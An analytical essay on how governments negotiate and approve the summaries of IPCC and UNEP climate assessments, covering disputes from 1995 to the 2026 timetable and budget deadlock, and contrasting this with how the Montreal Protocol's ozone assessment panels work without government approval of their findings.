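Saudi Arabia objected repeatedly during the session, including to text from a huddle that its delegates had not attended. Ben Santer, the lead author of the chapter on the causes of climate change, lost his temper and said the delegates could have raised their points there. The head of the delegation, Mohammad Al Sabban, answered that an author's job was "to serve the governments of the world, not to have an independent opinion". No other country stood with Saudi Arabia, and it withdrew its objection when faced with being the only country named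 in a footnote.

After Madrid, Santer revised the chapter to address comments and make it consistent with the summary. In June 1996 the physicist Frederick Seitz, writing in the *Wall Street Journal*, accused the IPCC of removing expressions of doubt from a text that scientists had already accepted. The IPCC's leaders replied that the changes followed its rules. The accusation was easy to believe because changing a chapter after its summary has been approved can look as if politicians have dictated the science. The IPCC now publishes a list of such changes, which at least lets readers check them.

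**The carbon budget, 2013.** A carbon budget is the total carbon dioxide that the world can emit while keeping warming below a given level. *Changing climate change* (Lahn, 2020) shows that the idea was absent from the 2007 assessment, which focused instead on the level at which to stabilise greenhouse gases in the air. A fixed total is politically awkward because countries can argue about who has already used it.

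Some governments opposed the carbon budget, and it was the last part of the 2013 summary on physical science to be approved. The authors had expected opposition and had prepared evidence to defend it. The final passage was almost twice as long as the original. According to Lahn, the concept later supported calls for net-zero emissions and campaigns to keep fossil fuels in the ground. Governments that wanted only harmless findings in the summary would probably have tried to delete this one.

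In Berlin in April 2014, governments fought over a graph of emissions by income group, one of several such figures in the draft summary. The climate treaty's old division of countries put most of the duty to cut emissions on a fixed list of developed ones. Grouping countries by income would have shown how fast emissions were growing in some countries not on that list.

Governments had already shown where they stood in their written comments. One reviewer, apparently from a developed country, called a statement about developed countries' responsibility "biased and factually incorrect", because developing countries had produced 48% of all emissions since 1850. China complained that the draft highlighted recent emissions selectively and ignored differences in population.

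A contact group met over three days but failed to agree. Delegates deleted the figures (*The Politics of Approval* counts four, Mach and colleagues three) and all the accompanying paragraphs. Opponents of the income categories openly gave the coming climate talks as their reason. The material stayed out of the summary even after some of the authors published the figures in *Science* and Robert Stavins, who had drafted the section on international cooperation, posted his complaint and the deleted text on his blog.

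**Climate justice, 2014.** Later that year, delegates nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from the summary of the Synthesis Report. The philosopher John Broome recalled that he and fellow authors threatened to resign. "They did not really want us to go," he wrote, in a passage De Pryck quotes. The delegates became more cooperative, and the two camps reached agreement the next day through go-betweens.

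Broome's story shows that authors can sometimes prevent a deletion by threatening to walk out, although their formal veto does not cover deletions. Governments would have little use for a summary whose scientists had left. But this is one participant's account, and the threat would lose its force if authors made it every time. It may also have been impossible to keep the income figures. In 2013 the authors could answer objections with evidence about how warming depends on total emissions, but evidence could not settle which grouping of countries was fair to use in a treaty.

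### Who is still in the room

The Interlaken session was due to end on a Friday. Delegates met in the evenings from Tuesday, worked until 2 am on Thursday and continued around the clock from Friday. They finished on Sunday evening, 49 hours late. The secretariat offered to rearrange flights for developing countries, but almost none of their delegates could stay to the end. On Saturday night one delegate, close to tears, said, "The ones struggling the most are the ones that are leaving." When Brazil's delegate left on Sunday, no South American country remained, and the African delegates had already gone.

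Earlier in the week, small delegations had been able to change the text. Tanzania and Timor-Leste, for example, asked for the least developed countries to be listed among the communities most vulnerable to climate change, and the authors added them. By Sunday, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin reporters, the remaining delegates had informally agreed to change only what they had to, since many thought it unfair to add or remove important information after others had left. The United States and Saudi Arabia, which rarely agreed that week, both urged the meeting to accept the authors' version of one headline statement. Exhaustion may therefore have protected the authors' wording in the last sections, to the disadvantage of countries that would have wanted to change it.

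It also made the work worse. When China asked why "developing countries" had become "developing regions" in a sentence on finance, an author said the authors were "as depleted as delegates" and could not remember, and they changed it back. The United States complained that successive additions were making a different sentence on finance harder to understand, then accepted it to avoid another huddle.

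Small delegations are at a disadvantage. *The Politics of Approval* finds that 104 of the 177 countries that had attended at least one Synthesis Report approval were represented by a single delegate, who cannot sit in the plenary and a contact group at the same time. Governments also differ in how much they prepare. In an IPCC survey, about 32% of respondents from developing countries and former communist economies said their governments had reviewed none of the reports in two assessment cycles, compared with 12.5% of those from developed countries. The sample was small, and the true gap is probably wider.

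About thirty countries do most of the talking. In the three working group approvals of 2021 and 2022, the EU and its members made 24% of the recorded interventions, India 15%, Saudi Arabia 11% and the United States 9%. Belonging to a group helps small delegations a little. Small island states coordinate so that one delegate can speak for a shared position while others follow discussions in another room. Caribbean countries became much more active in the 2021 and 2022 approvals.

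IPCC Secretary Abdalah Mokssit said that approval sessions always run over. Brazil and Mexico proposed planning longer meetings or paying for a second delegate from each developing country. Both would cost money, but neither would require changing the approval rules.

### Ownership or dilution

Supporters of line-by-line approval say it gives governments ownership of the findings. Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, told a UN summit in 2009 that governments had "full ownership" of the report because they had approved it. People generally expect governments not to dispute in the climate talks what they accepted in the summary. Campaigners have also begun to use the summaries as evidence in court, where it helps that the defendant state agreed to the text.

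Perhaps a better argument for approval is that it partly corrects an imbalance among the authors. Fourteen countries supplied 60% of the people who drafted the summaries in the fifth and sixth assessments, and the United States, Germany and Britain alone supplied a third. Approval gives other governments a chance to question what this group chose to emphasise. In Interlaken, for example, the draft said that 42% of historical carbon dioxide emissions dated from 1990 onwards, but it didn't give the share from before 1990. India, with support from China, Brazil, South Africa and others, asked for the earlier 58% as well. The authors confirmed that both numbers were correct, and the summary now includes both. Delegates also point out unclear wording, and De Pryck thinks most government comments make the text clearer.

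Critics reply that a text every government can accept will drift towards what one study calls "least-common denominator generalities". In the 2022 session on cutting emissions, Saudi Arabia tried at least seven times to insert the word "unabated", which would limit a statement to fossil fuels burned without capturing the carbon. Too many such qualifiers make a summary hard to follow. The 2022 summary grew from 31 to 53 pages during approval, and *The Politics of Approval* suggests that some governments may have wanted a document too long to circulate widely. In April 2007 an author reportedly walked out after objections from China and Saudi Arabia lowered the certainty of a statement about impacts, although accounts differ.

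John Houghton, the former leader of Working Group I, wrote in 2007 that governments had made no changes to the summaries for political or ideological reasons. That claim has been untenable since Berlin, where governments gave the negotiations as their reason for making changes. But the critics' case is much weaker for physical science. In 2007 China and Saudi Arabia tried to remove "very" from the finding that greenhouse gases had very likely caused most of the recent warming, and the word stayed in. In 2021 the final wording on human influence was firmer than what the authors had proposed. The clearest losses concern how to divide responsibility among countries, a question that authors can seldom settle with a measurement.

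Researchers could better test the two readings by showing independent readers pairs of sentences, one from the draft and one from the final text, without saying which is which, and asking which makes the stronger claim. If governments dilute the text, readers should choose the draft more often, and most of the weakening should happen in the plenary, after the authors' own redrafting. Researchers could start with the 886 revisions that Mach and colleagues published. They would also have to compare each pair with the chapter, because a weakened sentence may have been too strong before.

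That test would miss anything the authors had already removed to avoid a dispute. To identify these removals, someone could search the published drafts and comments for findings that governments objected to and that authors then cut from the summary before the plenary.

Ownership is harder to measure. Governments probably cite the summary more than the chapters simply because it is shorter, so a fairer comparison would be between governments that took an active part in a session and similar ones that left early or never came. If taking part creates ownership, the governments that did so should use the findings more in their own policy documents and dispute them less in the climate talks. Researchers would also need to study politicians, such as the members of parliament whom Kenny and Geese surveyed, because the delegates are mostly specialists.

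## What happens when governments withhold agreement

A government can take part in an approval session and still disown the result, as the United States did with the IPCC's 2018 special report on 1.5°C of warming. Withholding agreement earlier does more damage, and members of a body that decides by consensus can do so when it approves a summary, sets a timetable or agrees a budget.

### Disowning an approved report

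De Pryck quotes minutes in which the US stated that approval was not an endorsement of "all of the findings". The statement did not change the summary, and other governments could still cite every line of it, but US negotiators could refer to the statement if anyone used the report against them.

At the UN climate talks that December, the United States and three other governments refused to "welcome" the report and would agree only to note it. De Pryck explains that they worried others would use it to call for more stringent action. The talks had requested the report three years earlier, but they also work by consensus, so four countries could block the wording. The final decision thanked the IPCC, welcomed the report's "timely completion" and invited countries to use it, without taking a position on its findings.

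Neither refusal seems to have done the report much harm, since it still gave the 1.5°C target new legitimacy.

### A summary that governments could not agree

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes its Global Environment Outlook, a broad survey of the state of the environment, roughly every five years. According to UN Web TV (2025), 287 scientists from 82 countries produced the seventh edition. Like the IPCC, UNEP asks governments to approve a summary line by line. UNEP's *An Ambitious Roadmap to a Green and Prosperous Future* lists two rounds of government comments on drafts of the summary, starting in November 2024 and August 2025. Governments then met in Nairobi for five days in late October 2025 and failed to agree, which UNEP said had never happened before.

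The news agency AFP, which saw the minutes, reported in *Fight over fossil fuels nixes key text of UN environment report* (published by eNCA) that Saudi Arabia and the United States opposed references to phasing out fossil fuels. Other countries objected to language on gender, conflict and environmentally harmful subsidies, according to AFP. The European Union, the UK and several others complained of "diversion attempts" but named nobody.

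Robert Watson, who co-chaired the report and once chaired the IPCC, put much of the blame on the United States. Power Shift Africa's *EXPOSED*, an article by a campaign group, quotes him telling the BBC that the US skipped the meeting, joined by teleconference at the very end and said it could not agree with most of the report. He took this to cover climate change, biodiversity, fossil fuels, plastics and subsidies. UNEP's head, Inger Andersen, also remembered the US speaking only at the end, but she told AFP that several countries had "significant disagreements" and defended their right to dissent. The minutes support her claim that several countries disagreed. With so many subjects in dispute, the summary might well have failed even if the US had not joined the meeting.

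In Berlin in 2014, governments reached agreement on an IPCC summary by deleting the figures they disputed. That would have been harder in Nairobi, where governments disputed so many subjects that deleting them all would have left very little. According to Power Shift Africa, the authors refused to "water down or change their findings" in the full report.

UNEP published the full report of about 1,200 pages on 9 December 2025 without a summary for policymakers or any other negotiated text in its place. Journalists got their short version from the people presenting the report. Watson told them, "We clearly have to eliminate the use of fossil fuels over the coming decades." Saudi Arabia would never have approved that sentence. Without a negotiated summary, Watson could speak more freely, but he could not claim that governments agreed with him.

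The report's standing suffered further that week, when environment ministers and officials met in Nairobi for the UN Environment Assembly, which oversees UNEP. Delegates could not agree on how to refer to the report in their decision on UNEP's strategy for 2026 to 2029, so they left out any mention of it, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–12 December 2025* (2025). The ministers' declaration welcomed the report's launch, much as the 2018 climate talks had welcomed the completion of the IPCC's report.

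### The timetable of the Seventh Assessment Report

Governments can also hold up an assessment years before there is a summary to approve. In each of the IPCC's first six cycles, they agreed a timetable 7 to 23 months after the start, according to Carbon Brief. Climate Analytics (2025), a research institute whose head favours a faster schedule, describes the timetable as a procedural matter that governments do not usually negotiate. The seventh cycle began in July 2023 and still had no timetable for its three working group reports 41 months later, in December 2026.

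The dispute is about the global stocktake, the review of progress that countries carry out every five years under the Paris Agreement. The current one ends at a summit in November 2028. The October 2026 session in Addis Ababa started with three options, expanded them to seven and finished with the four that Bomzan lists.

| Option | Physical science | Impacts | Cutting emissions | Reports ready for the November 2028 summit |
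|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 | Three |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 | Two |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 | One |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 | Three |

The working groups' co-chairs had proposed the first option a year earlier. The third was based on comments by Saudi Arabia and India, but India objected to the label because governments had expressed a preference for parts of an option without taking a view on all of it.

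*IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026) reports that many developed countries, the small island states and the least developed countries want all three reports in 2028. Under the Paris Agreement, countries have promised to consider the "best available science" in the stocktake. The 2023 stocktake drew on the IPCC's sixth assessment. Bill Hare, head of Climate Analytics, told Carbon Brief that IPCC authors attended that stocktake's workshops and could push back when governments made weak arguments. The Netherlands said that reports delivered after the stocktake would be much less relevant to policy.

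India, Saudi Arabia, Russia, China and Kenya want more time. They argue that a 2028 deadline gives the authors, whom the IPCC selected only in August 2025, about three years. Reviews would overlap, so a government with a few climate officials would have to comment on two enormous drafts at once. Three approval sessions would then follow within a few months, in a year when the same officials are also preparing for the climate talks. An early deadline also means an early cut-off for literature, which would exclude more work by researchers in poorer countries, who find it harder to publish in journals. Patricia Nying'uro, Kenya's focal point, said the faster schedule lacked "adequate time for developing countries to conduct research, publish their findings" and contribute properly.

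These governments also deny that the IPCC has any particular obligation to the stocktake. Saudi Arabia said that the panel "serves a broader mandate". The panel has never agreed to align its cycles with the stocktake. In the previous cycle it set up a task group to consider a five-year cycle, a ten-year cycle with interim updates, or the usual seven years with special reports timed for each stocktake, but the group ended in deadlock.

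Supporters of the faster schedule have answered some of these objections. The co-chairs said they had planned the overlapping reviews so that experts could read two drafts side by side. Saint Kitts and Nevis pointed out that this cycle has fewer special reports than the last. Luxembourg argued that the pandemic had delayed the sixth assessment, so the fifth was a fairer comparison. Carbon Brief's table gives the dates of earlier cycles, which allow a rough check.

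| Cycle | From the start to the last working group report | From the first working group report to the last |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 61 months | 3 months |
| Fifth | 72 months | 7 months |
| Sixth | 78 months | 8 months |
| Seventh, option 1 | 62 months | 4 months |
| Seventh, option 2 | 67 months | 9 months |
| Seventh, option 3 | 72 months | 14 months |
| Seventh, option 4 | 63 months | 6 months |

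Option 1 would be ten months shorter than the fifth cycle, so Luxembourg's comparison doesn't help its case much. Option 1 would be about as long as the fourth cycle, whose authors had far fewer papers and comments to deal with. Option 3 would take exactly as long as the fifth cycle but would spread the reports out more than ever before. Option 2 falls between them and looks like a compromise, but it would keep the stocktake from using the report on cutting emissions, which has the most awkward implications for countries that sell or burn a lot of fossil fuel.

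This is one reason some observers doubt the slower camp's motives. Yao Zhe of Greenpeace East Asia told Carbon Brief that the camp resembles the group that has slowed or blocked talks on cutting emissions. De Pryck said, "Clearly, there is obstruction," but she also found some of the comments on inclusivity legitimate. The complaint about capacity is well founded, since many governments send one delegate or review no drafts. But the least developed countries and small islands, which have the fewest officials and researchers, have asked as groups for the faster schedule. The co-chairs also offered longer reviews, which moved the last two approvals back by a month or two, but this did not win over the slower camp.

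Delay also favours governments that want a slower timetable. IPCC chair Jim Skea warned in April 2026 that the reports could all appear by the end of 2028 only if governments chose a timetable by the end of 2026. They have put off the decision to a meeting in Singapore in March 2027. If Skea was right, the governments that wanted a slower timetable will get most of what they wanted without the others' agreement. The faster schedule may still be possible, because as of October 2025 the authors were working to dates that would have allowed all three approvals by July 2028.

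### The budget

The timetable dispute spread to the budget because the proposed timetables require different meetings in 2027. Paying for a particular author meeting or review period can mean choosing a timetable, so some countries objected to budget proposals that seemed to favour one they opposed. The Addis Ababa session ended with neither a timetable nor a budget. Skea suspended it after it overran and many delegations from the least developed countries and small islands had to leave (Varadhan, 2026, *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal on major review*). In Hangzhou in February 2025, the panel had made its final decisions without them.

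In a post quoted by Carbon Brief, Chilean delegate Fabrice Lambert explained that without an agreed budget, the IPCC's secretariat is not allowed to spend even the money it already has on daily work, author meetings or panel sessions. A government can therefore stop the work by withholding agreement on the budget, even if it pays its contribution. Many governments were also withholding money, or at least paying late. The Pacific news service PINA reported that an IPCC official told delegates the panel had received 19% of its approved 2026 budget by the time of the mid-year climate meetings in Bonn. *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit* (Berwyn, 2026) covered a November open letter in which scientists working on the reports warned about the shortage and the timetable.

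The session resumed online in the first week of December, although more than 30 African countries had warned that unreliable electricity and internet connections would make it hard for them to take part. Chad's negotiator, Hamid Abakar Souleymane, said that fewer than ten managed to. Both sides in the timetable dispute say they are defending developing countries, but most African countries were absent from the meeting that kept the IPCC running.

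Governments agreed only a partial budget for 2027. Skea called it a "severe compromise" that avoided a financial "precipice". The IPCC was more positive in its press release, saying that work could continue on all the planned reports. According to Carbon Brief, Robert Vautard, co-chair of the working group on physical science, told Le Figaro that this was "optimistic", even "misleading", because the work would go on "under very difficult conditions".

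### Leaving

In a memorandum of 7 January 2026, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies and treaties, including the IPCC and the UN climate convention. The US had stayed away from the Hangzhou session almost a year earlier, according to TerraDaily.

The main practical effect is the loss of US money. The effect on the writing has been smaller because observer organisations can also nominate authors. This lets US scientists take part without their government, and dozens still do.

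A government that leaves also gives up its chance to object. The United States did more to block UNEP's summary by phoning in for the last minutes than it could have done by staying away. In Interlaken in 2023, US delegates asked several times to keep the authors' wording, so their absence from IPCC sessions removes a defender of the text as well as an occasional opponent. The absence may not be permanent, because without a formal exit a US delegation could presumably attend the next approval session and object like any other.

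### Which parts survive

The chapters have survived all of these disputes. UNEP published its full report, and chapter drafting for the IPCC's seventh assessment has continued without an agreed timetable. Skea said in April 2026 that the timetable dispute had not held up the science.

Before governments approve a summary, a few objectors can prevent all of it from being published, and most policymakers will not read the full 1,200-page report instead. After approval, an unhappy government can add a statement to the minutes or dispute whether to "welcome" the report, but it cannot change the summary's text.

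Money and dates are easier to block, because they need fresh agreement during the cycle and a government can hold them up without disputing a finding. Late reports would still be accurate, but the stocktake would go ahead without them. De Pryck expects governments to turn to other sources, such as UNEP's annual reports on emissions and adaptation or the work of the International Energy Agency. Some of these sources are good, but governments have not approved their findings line by line.

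UNEP's experience may also make a failed summary look less serious than it would be at the IPCC. Governments have approved every IPCC summary so far. They must also accept the chapters, and those that had just rejected a summary might refuse.

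## How ozone assessments work without line-by-line approval

UNEP was left without a summary in Nairobi because governments had to agree on the wording and could not. Ozone assessments avoid that risk because governments do not negotiate the findings. Governments tell the scientists which questions to answer and later decide what to do about the answers.

This division of labour goes back to Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol. The treaty's members, known as its parties, must review its controls on ozone-depleting chemicals at least every four years, on the basis of "available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information". They must also convene panels of experts, who report their conclusions to the parties. The preface to WMO's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) lists ten major assessments, including one every four years since 1994. The treaty sets the ozone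 panels' deadline, whereas no treaty clause ties the IPCC's reports to the global stocktake, so the IPCC's members can argue for years about whether the reports should be ready for it.

### The parties' questions

In October 2023 the parties agreed on what they wanted from the panels by 31 December 2026. *Decision XXXV/3*, published by the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's UN office, lists ten topics for the Scientific Assessment Panel. Some come up every time, such as the state of the ozone layer and its likely future. Others are newer concerns, including rocket launches, satellites and proposals to cool the planet by releasing particles into the stratosphere.

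One of the topics requires the panel to compare the emissions implied by countries' own reports with the emissions scientists calculate from measurements of the air, and to try to explain any difference. A large unexplained difference may mean that someone is breaking the treaty.

The parties have also asked the panels to tell them of "any significant developments" that deserve their notice, so the panels can raise problems that no government has asked about. In July 2026 Lesotho proposed a request for information on nitrous oxide, which it called the last ozone-depleting substance outside the treaty's controls, and then withdrew the proposal. The scientists had already covered the gas in 2022, when they calculated that cutting human emissions of it by 3%, averaged over 2023 to 2070, would thicken the ozone layer by about 0.5 Dobson units, compared with a global average of roughly 300.

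### How the scientists write and sign off the answers

The executive summary of the 2026 assessment is already out, and the full report is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). NOAA is the US agency for ocean and atmospheric research, and one of its scientists is among the panel's four co-chairs. The schedule published by NOAA shows the order of work:

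1. In 2024 the organisers sent scientists a discussion paper for comment, and settled who would lead the chapters and who would serve as review editors.
2. Chapter teams formed in January and February 2025. They had rough drafts ready by 7 April, and the lead authors discussed them in York the following week.
3. Outside experts reviewed fuller drafts by correspondence in September and October. The authors then spent two months on the comments, with the review editors involved.
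4. Second drafts were due at the end of January 2026. The steering committee reviewed them, and outside experts did so again in late April.
5. Journals had to have accepted every cited paper by 1 June, and the authors had to finish the chapters by 30 June.
6. Authors and reviewers met in Geneva from 20 to 24 July to settle the executive summary.
7. The summary was due at the Ozone Secretariat in September, and the full report is due on 31 December.

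Governments play a small part in the early steps. For the 2022 assessment, they could suggest experts from their own countries, and the co-chairs asked both scientists and policymakers to comment on the outline. Governments later had no separate round of comments on the chapters.

The Geneva meeting somewhat resembles an IPCC approval session, except that no diplomats take part. In 2022 the steering committee brought a draft summary, and the 74 people present revised it and approved it line by line. Besides the steering committee and the lead authors, they included review editors, some co-authors, a few invited experts, and reviewers chosen by the review editors. A reviewer who had criticised a chapter could therefore be there to check whether the summary dealt with the objection. Participants also wrote the two pages of highlights at the front, so the part busy officials are most likely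 to read had no separate outside review.

The panel can work faster because it has no negotiation to prepare for. In 2026, a journal had to accept a paper at least seven weeks before the summary meeting for the panel to cite it, whereas the IPCC's cut-off for its 2021 physical science report was six months before governments met. The process is also much smaller. The 2022 ozone assessment drew just over 3,500 review comments on its first drafts, a little more than twice as many as the IPCC chapter with the glacier error received alone. About 230 scientists from 30 countries wrote and reviewed the assessment. The IPCC's 2021 report had authors from 66 countries, so the ozone panel is, if anything, less representative.

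The summary shows the parties what particular measures would achieve, but doesn't recommend policies. For example, some ozone-depleting chemicals are still legal as raw materials for other products. According to WMO, ending emissions from this use would bring chlorine and bromine over the middle latitudes back to their 1980 level almost four years sooner. A government can compare that figure with the cost to its chemical industry.

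### The technology panel

Officials also need to know whether they can do without a chemical. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel advises them on this, because atmospheric scientists cannot. Its specialist committees cover uses such as foams, refrigeration and fumigation. Many committee members work for, or advise, companies that make or use the controlled chemicals. These members know whether a substitute works in a real factory and what it costs, which outsiders would have trouble finding out.

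They also have an obvious stake in the panel's conclusions. The parties adopted terms of reference and a code of conduct for the panel in 1996, tightened its disclosure rules in 2006 through *Decision XVIII/19*, and replaced them all in 2012 with *Decision XXIV/8*. Under the 2012 rules, members serve as individual experts, whoever nominated them, and take no instructions from governments or companies. They must declare their interests, including financial ones, and may have to withdraw from work where they have a conflict.

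The panel works by consensus, but its reports must reflect any minority views "appropriately". This protects dissenters more than the IPCC's rules do, since IPCC authors first decide whether a differing view is valid or well supported enough to include. But "appropriately" still leaves the majority a good deal of discretion over how long the dissent may be and whether it appears beside the finding or in an annex.

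Disclosure tells readers who employs an expert, but it may not remove the bias. A mix of members is probably better protection. A company that sells the old chemical wants the assessment to find that no substitute works, while a company that sells the substitute wants the opposite, and each has engineers who can spot the other's exaggerations. This protection fails if the whole industry wants the same answer.

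Governments cannot edit the panel's reports, but they can question its members in public and ask for further work. In May 2026 the panel estimated that the treaty's Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries comply, would need $1.28 to $1.76 billion for 2027 to 2029. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) describes how delegates challenged that estimate in Bangkok. The panel told the United States that it had calculated the reductions from countries' baselines rather than their actual consumption. It conceded to Japan that it had been optimistic in assuming that 19 more countries would ratify the treaty's latest amendment. Countries with low consumption, such as Cuba, complained that the estimates left out costs they would have to pay.

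The delegates gave the panel a list of points to address in a supplementary report. According to the Ozone Secretariat, they agreed in November on $695 million, of which only $360 million was new money. The total was a little over half the low end of the panel's May estimate. Governments may trust the panel's technical knowledge, but they do not automatically fund its cost estimates.

### Methyl bromide

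Farmers used methyl bromide to kill pests in the soil before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes, and others used it to fumigate grain stores and mills. The experts assessed the science, technology and economics of methyl bromide in a special report in 1992, and the parties brought it under control later that year. The treaty's annex lists its ozone-depleting potential, which compares the damage a kilogram of a chemical does to the ozone layer with that done by a kilogram of CFC-11, a gas once commonly used to make foam. *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* records the change in this number from 0.7 to 0.6 in 1995. The parties made the correction even though it rated methyl bromide as less harmful than before.

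Substitutes for methyl bromide caused far more trouble, because a fumigant that worked in one soil or climate could fail in another, and growers feared losing sales to competitors abroad. Developed countries were to stop using methyl bromide in 2005, except for what the treaty's parties agreed were "critical uses". A government that wanted an exemption had to request a specific amount for a particular crop. The technology panel's methyl bromide committee checked whether a workable alternative existed and recommended an amount, and the parties made the decision.

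The United States asked for an exemption for 2005 equal to about 39% of what it had used in 1991. The treaty had limited developed countries to 30% in the two years before the ban, so the request would have let American growers use more of the chemical after the ban than before it. The parties could not agree in November 2003 and had to hold an extraordinary meeting in March 2004. They settled on 35%, with no more than 30% from new production and the rest from stocks.

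In *From Precaution to Profit* (2013), the sociologist Brian Gareau argues that the treaty's precautionary approach gave way here to the protection of particular growers. His argument is hard to dispute for 2005. The test for a critical use included whether losing the chemical would cause significant market disruption, and how much disruption is significant cannot be determined from soil chemistry. Industry experts on the committee could say how well an alternative worked, but when they judged which costs were "feasible", they also decided who would bear them.

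The exemptions shrank. By 2016 the American exemption was about 235 tonnes, less than 1% of the 1991 level. Each request had to pass the committee again, so growers had to keep explaining why the alternatives still would not work. New fumigants and growing methods arrived over the same period, and nobody has cleanly separated their effect from that of the reviews.

The treaty's limits do not cover fumigation of traded goods, which importing countries often require to keep out pests. WMO's 2022 summary calculates that ending emissions from this fumigation would return the middle latitudes to 1980 levels of chlorine and bromine two years sooner, and adds that previous assessments had noted this. Governments do not have to act on a finding, even if an assessment panel repeats it every four years.

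### The unexpected CFC-11

CFC-11 was mainly used to make insulating foam, and the treaty had ended its production worldwide by 2010. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the concentration of CFC-11 in the air had fallen only about half as fast since 2012 as before. Annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter. Old foam and refrigerators leak CFC-11, but these leaks could not easily account for the rise, so somebody was probably making it again.

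The discovery came from a monitoring network and a research paper, before the parties had asked the panels about it. That November they asked the scientific and technology panels to look into the emissions, and both gave interim findings in 2019. The scientific panel studied how much CFC-11 was escaping and from where, while the technology panel studied its possible uses and thought insulating foam the most likely. Meanwhile, Matthew Rigby and colleagues had used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, where the authorities were already inspecting foam makers.

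Global emissions dropped by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to roughly their level before the rise. Published measurements, an investigation by campaigners and Chinese enforcement probably caused most of the drop. The Scientific Assessment Panel's full report on the affair came out in 2021, too late to have contributed. But the panels had given the parties a shared account of the evidence while it was still coming in, which made it harder for anyone to dismiss the first paper as a mistake.

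The highlights of WMO's 2022 summary say of the unexpected emissions that observations "revealed the source region for at least half of these emissions", but they do not name the region. Scientists can evidently word findings diplomatically even when no government delegation is present. The highlights state more openly that gaps in monitoring and leaks from old products make it impossible to tell whether all the emissions have stopped.

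The same panels have had less success with HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that is a by-product of making a common refrigerant. In 2022 they reported that emissions were up to eight times larger than expected. The parties asked for more analysis, and the panels responded in September 2024 and September 2025, according to the Ozone Secretariat's list of reports. The gap between actual and expected emissions was one of the more contentious items at the 2025 meeting, according to IISD, the institute that publishes the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. In November 2026 the parties considered another update, encouraged countries to share data voluntarily and again asked the scientists for more analysis.

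The two cases differ, so this may not be timidity. CFC-11 production was illegal everywhere, and the authorities could look for small illegal factories. HFC-23 comes from large, legal plants, so an accurate figure could reflect badly on governments' own reports.

### Why governments trusted findings they had not negotiated

Most explanations of the ozone panels' influence are about the problem they dealt with. JBA Risk Management's *How humanity successfully averted an environmental catastrophe* gives the usual explanation, which is that only a few companies made the few chemicals that needed controlling, and those chemicals had few uses. DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. In March 1988 an international group of scientists reported that ozone was already declining beyond Antarctica, and within two weeks DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. That announcement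 changed the outlook for ozone more than any one oil company's announcement could have changed the outlook for the climate.

Cutting CFCs also cost little compared with the benefits. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) cites US government estimates from the time of the treaty that cutting CFCs alone would gain the United States about $1,373 billion, mostly from skin cancer deaths avoided over more than a century, at a cost of $21 billion. Estimates that reach so far ahead are very uncertain, but the benefits would exceed the costs even if they had been overestimated sixtyfold. A government in that position has little reason to dispute the wording of the science. This fits the view of Andresen and colleagues that scientific advice matters most where political conflict is mild.

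Edward Parson gives the assessments more credit in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), the most detailed history of how they worked. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, several national bodies published their own assessments, and an official who disliked one could cite another. Then about 150 scientists wrote a single international assessment, dated 1985, without asking governments to approve the text. It showed that continued growth in CFCs would cause serious ozone loss. Parson argues that its authority mattered more than any new discovery in it. Governments and companies that opposed controls stopped disputing the basic science and argued about costs instead.

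Parson also thinks the technology panel changed what it was assessing. Companies sent good engineers because they could learn at the meetings what rivals were trying and who might buy a substitute. The engineers solved problems together, so alternatives arrived sooner than industry had forecast, and the parties could tighten the controls. If he is right, the availability of substitutes was partly a result of the procedure, not wholly a lucky feature of the problem.

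Other historians give formal assessment a smaller role. Parson plays down the Antarctic ozone hole's effect on the 1987 negotiations, because scientists had not yet established its cause and negotiators left it out of their calculations. Karen Litfin, in *Ozone Discourses* (1994), argues that it influenced them anyway, by making a precautionary treaty seem sensible. Andresen and colleagues likewise treat the hole as an external shock that sped up the talks by attracting media attention. These accounts can be combined, since an alarming discovery could have made governments want a treaty and the shared assessment could have removed their best excuse for refusing one. But with only one case, nobody can say how the talks would have gone if either had been missing.

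The treaty's design made it easier for governments to accept findings, because no single finding committed them to the whole phase-out. In 1987 they agreed only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They agreed to a complete phase-out in 1990 and brought the date forward in 1992, each time after a new assessment. Later meetings followed the same pattern.

| Assessment | Next decision by the parties |
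|---|---|
| 1989 | 1990: tighter limits, and controls on more CFCs and two other chemicals |
| 1991, with a supplement on methyl bromide in 1992 | 1992: tighter limits, and first controls on methyl bromide and on the HCFCs that were replacing CFCs |
| 1994 | 1995: further adjustments |
| 1998 | 1999: more controls on HCFCs |
| 2006 | 2007: further adjustments |

The timetable puts the assessments before the decisions, so the order alone does not prove that the assessments caused them. But the timetable did mean that a government worried about an overestimate knew it could look at the evidence again in four years. The parties can also use an "adjustment" to tighten limits on a chemical the treaty already covers, and it takes effect without each country having to ratify it. The parties have always decided by consensus. When a dispute over committee seats threatened to go to a vote in July 2026,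 the treaty's executive secretary pointed out that it would be their first vote.

It also helped that results could be measured, which is mostly due to the nature of the ozone problem. Scientists can collect air and check whether a banned chemical is declining. Ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third since around 2000, relative to their level before the ozone hole, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025). ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reported that the 2026 hole was the largest in a decade and covered 10.5 million square miles at its peak. Weather changes the size of the hole from year to year, so governments still need somebody to tell them that recovery is on track.

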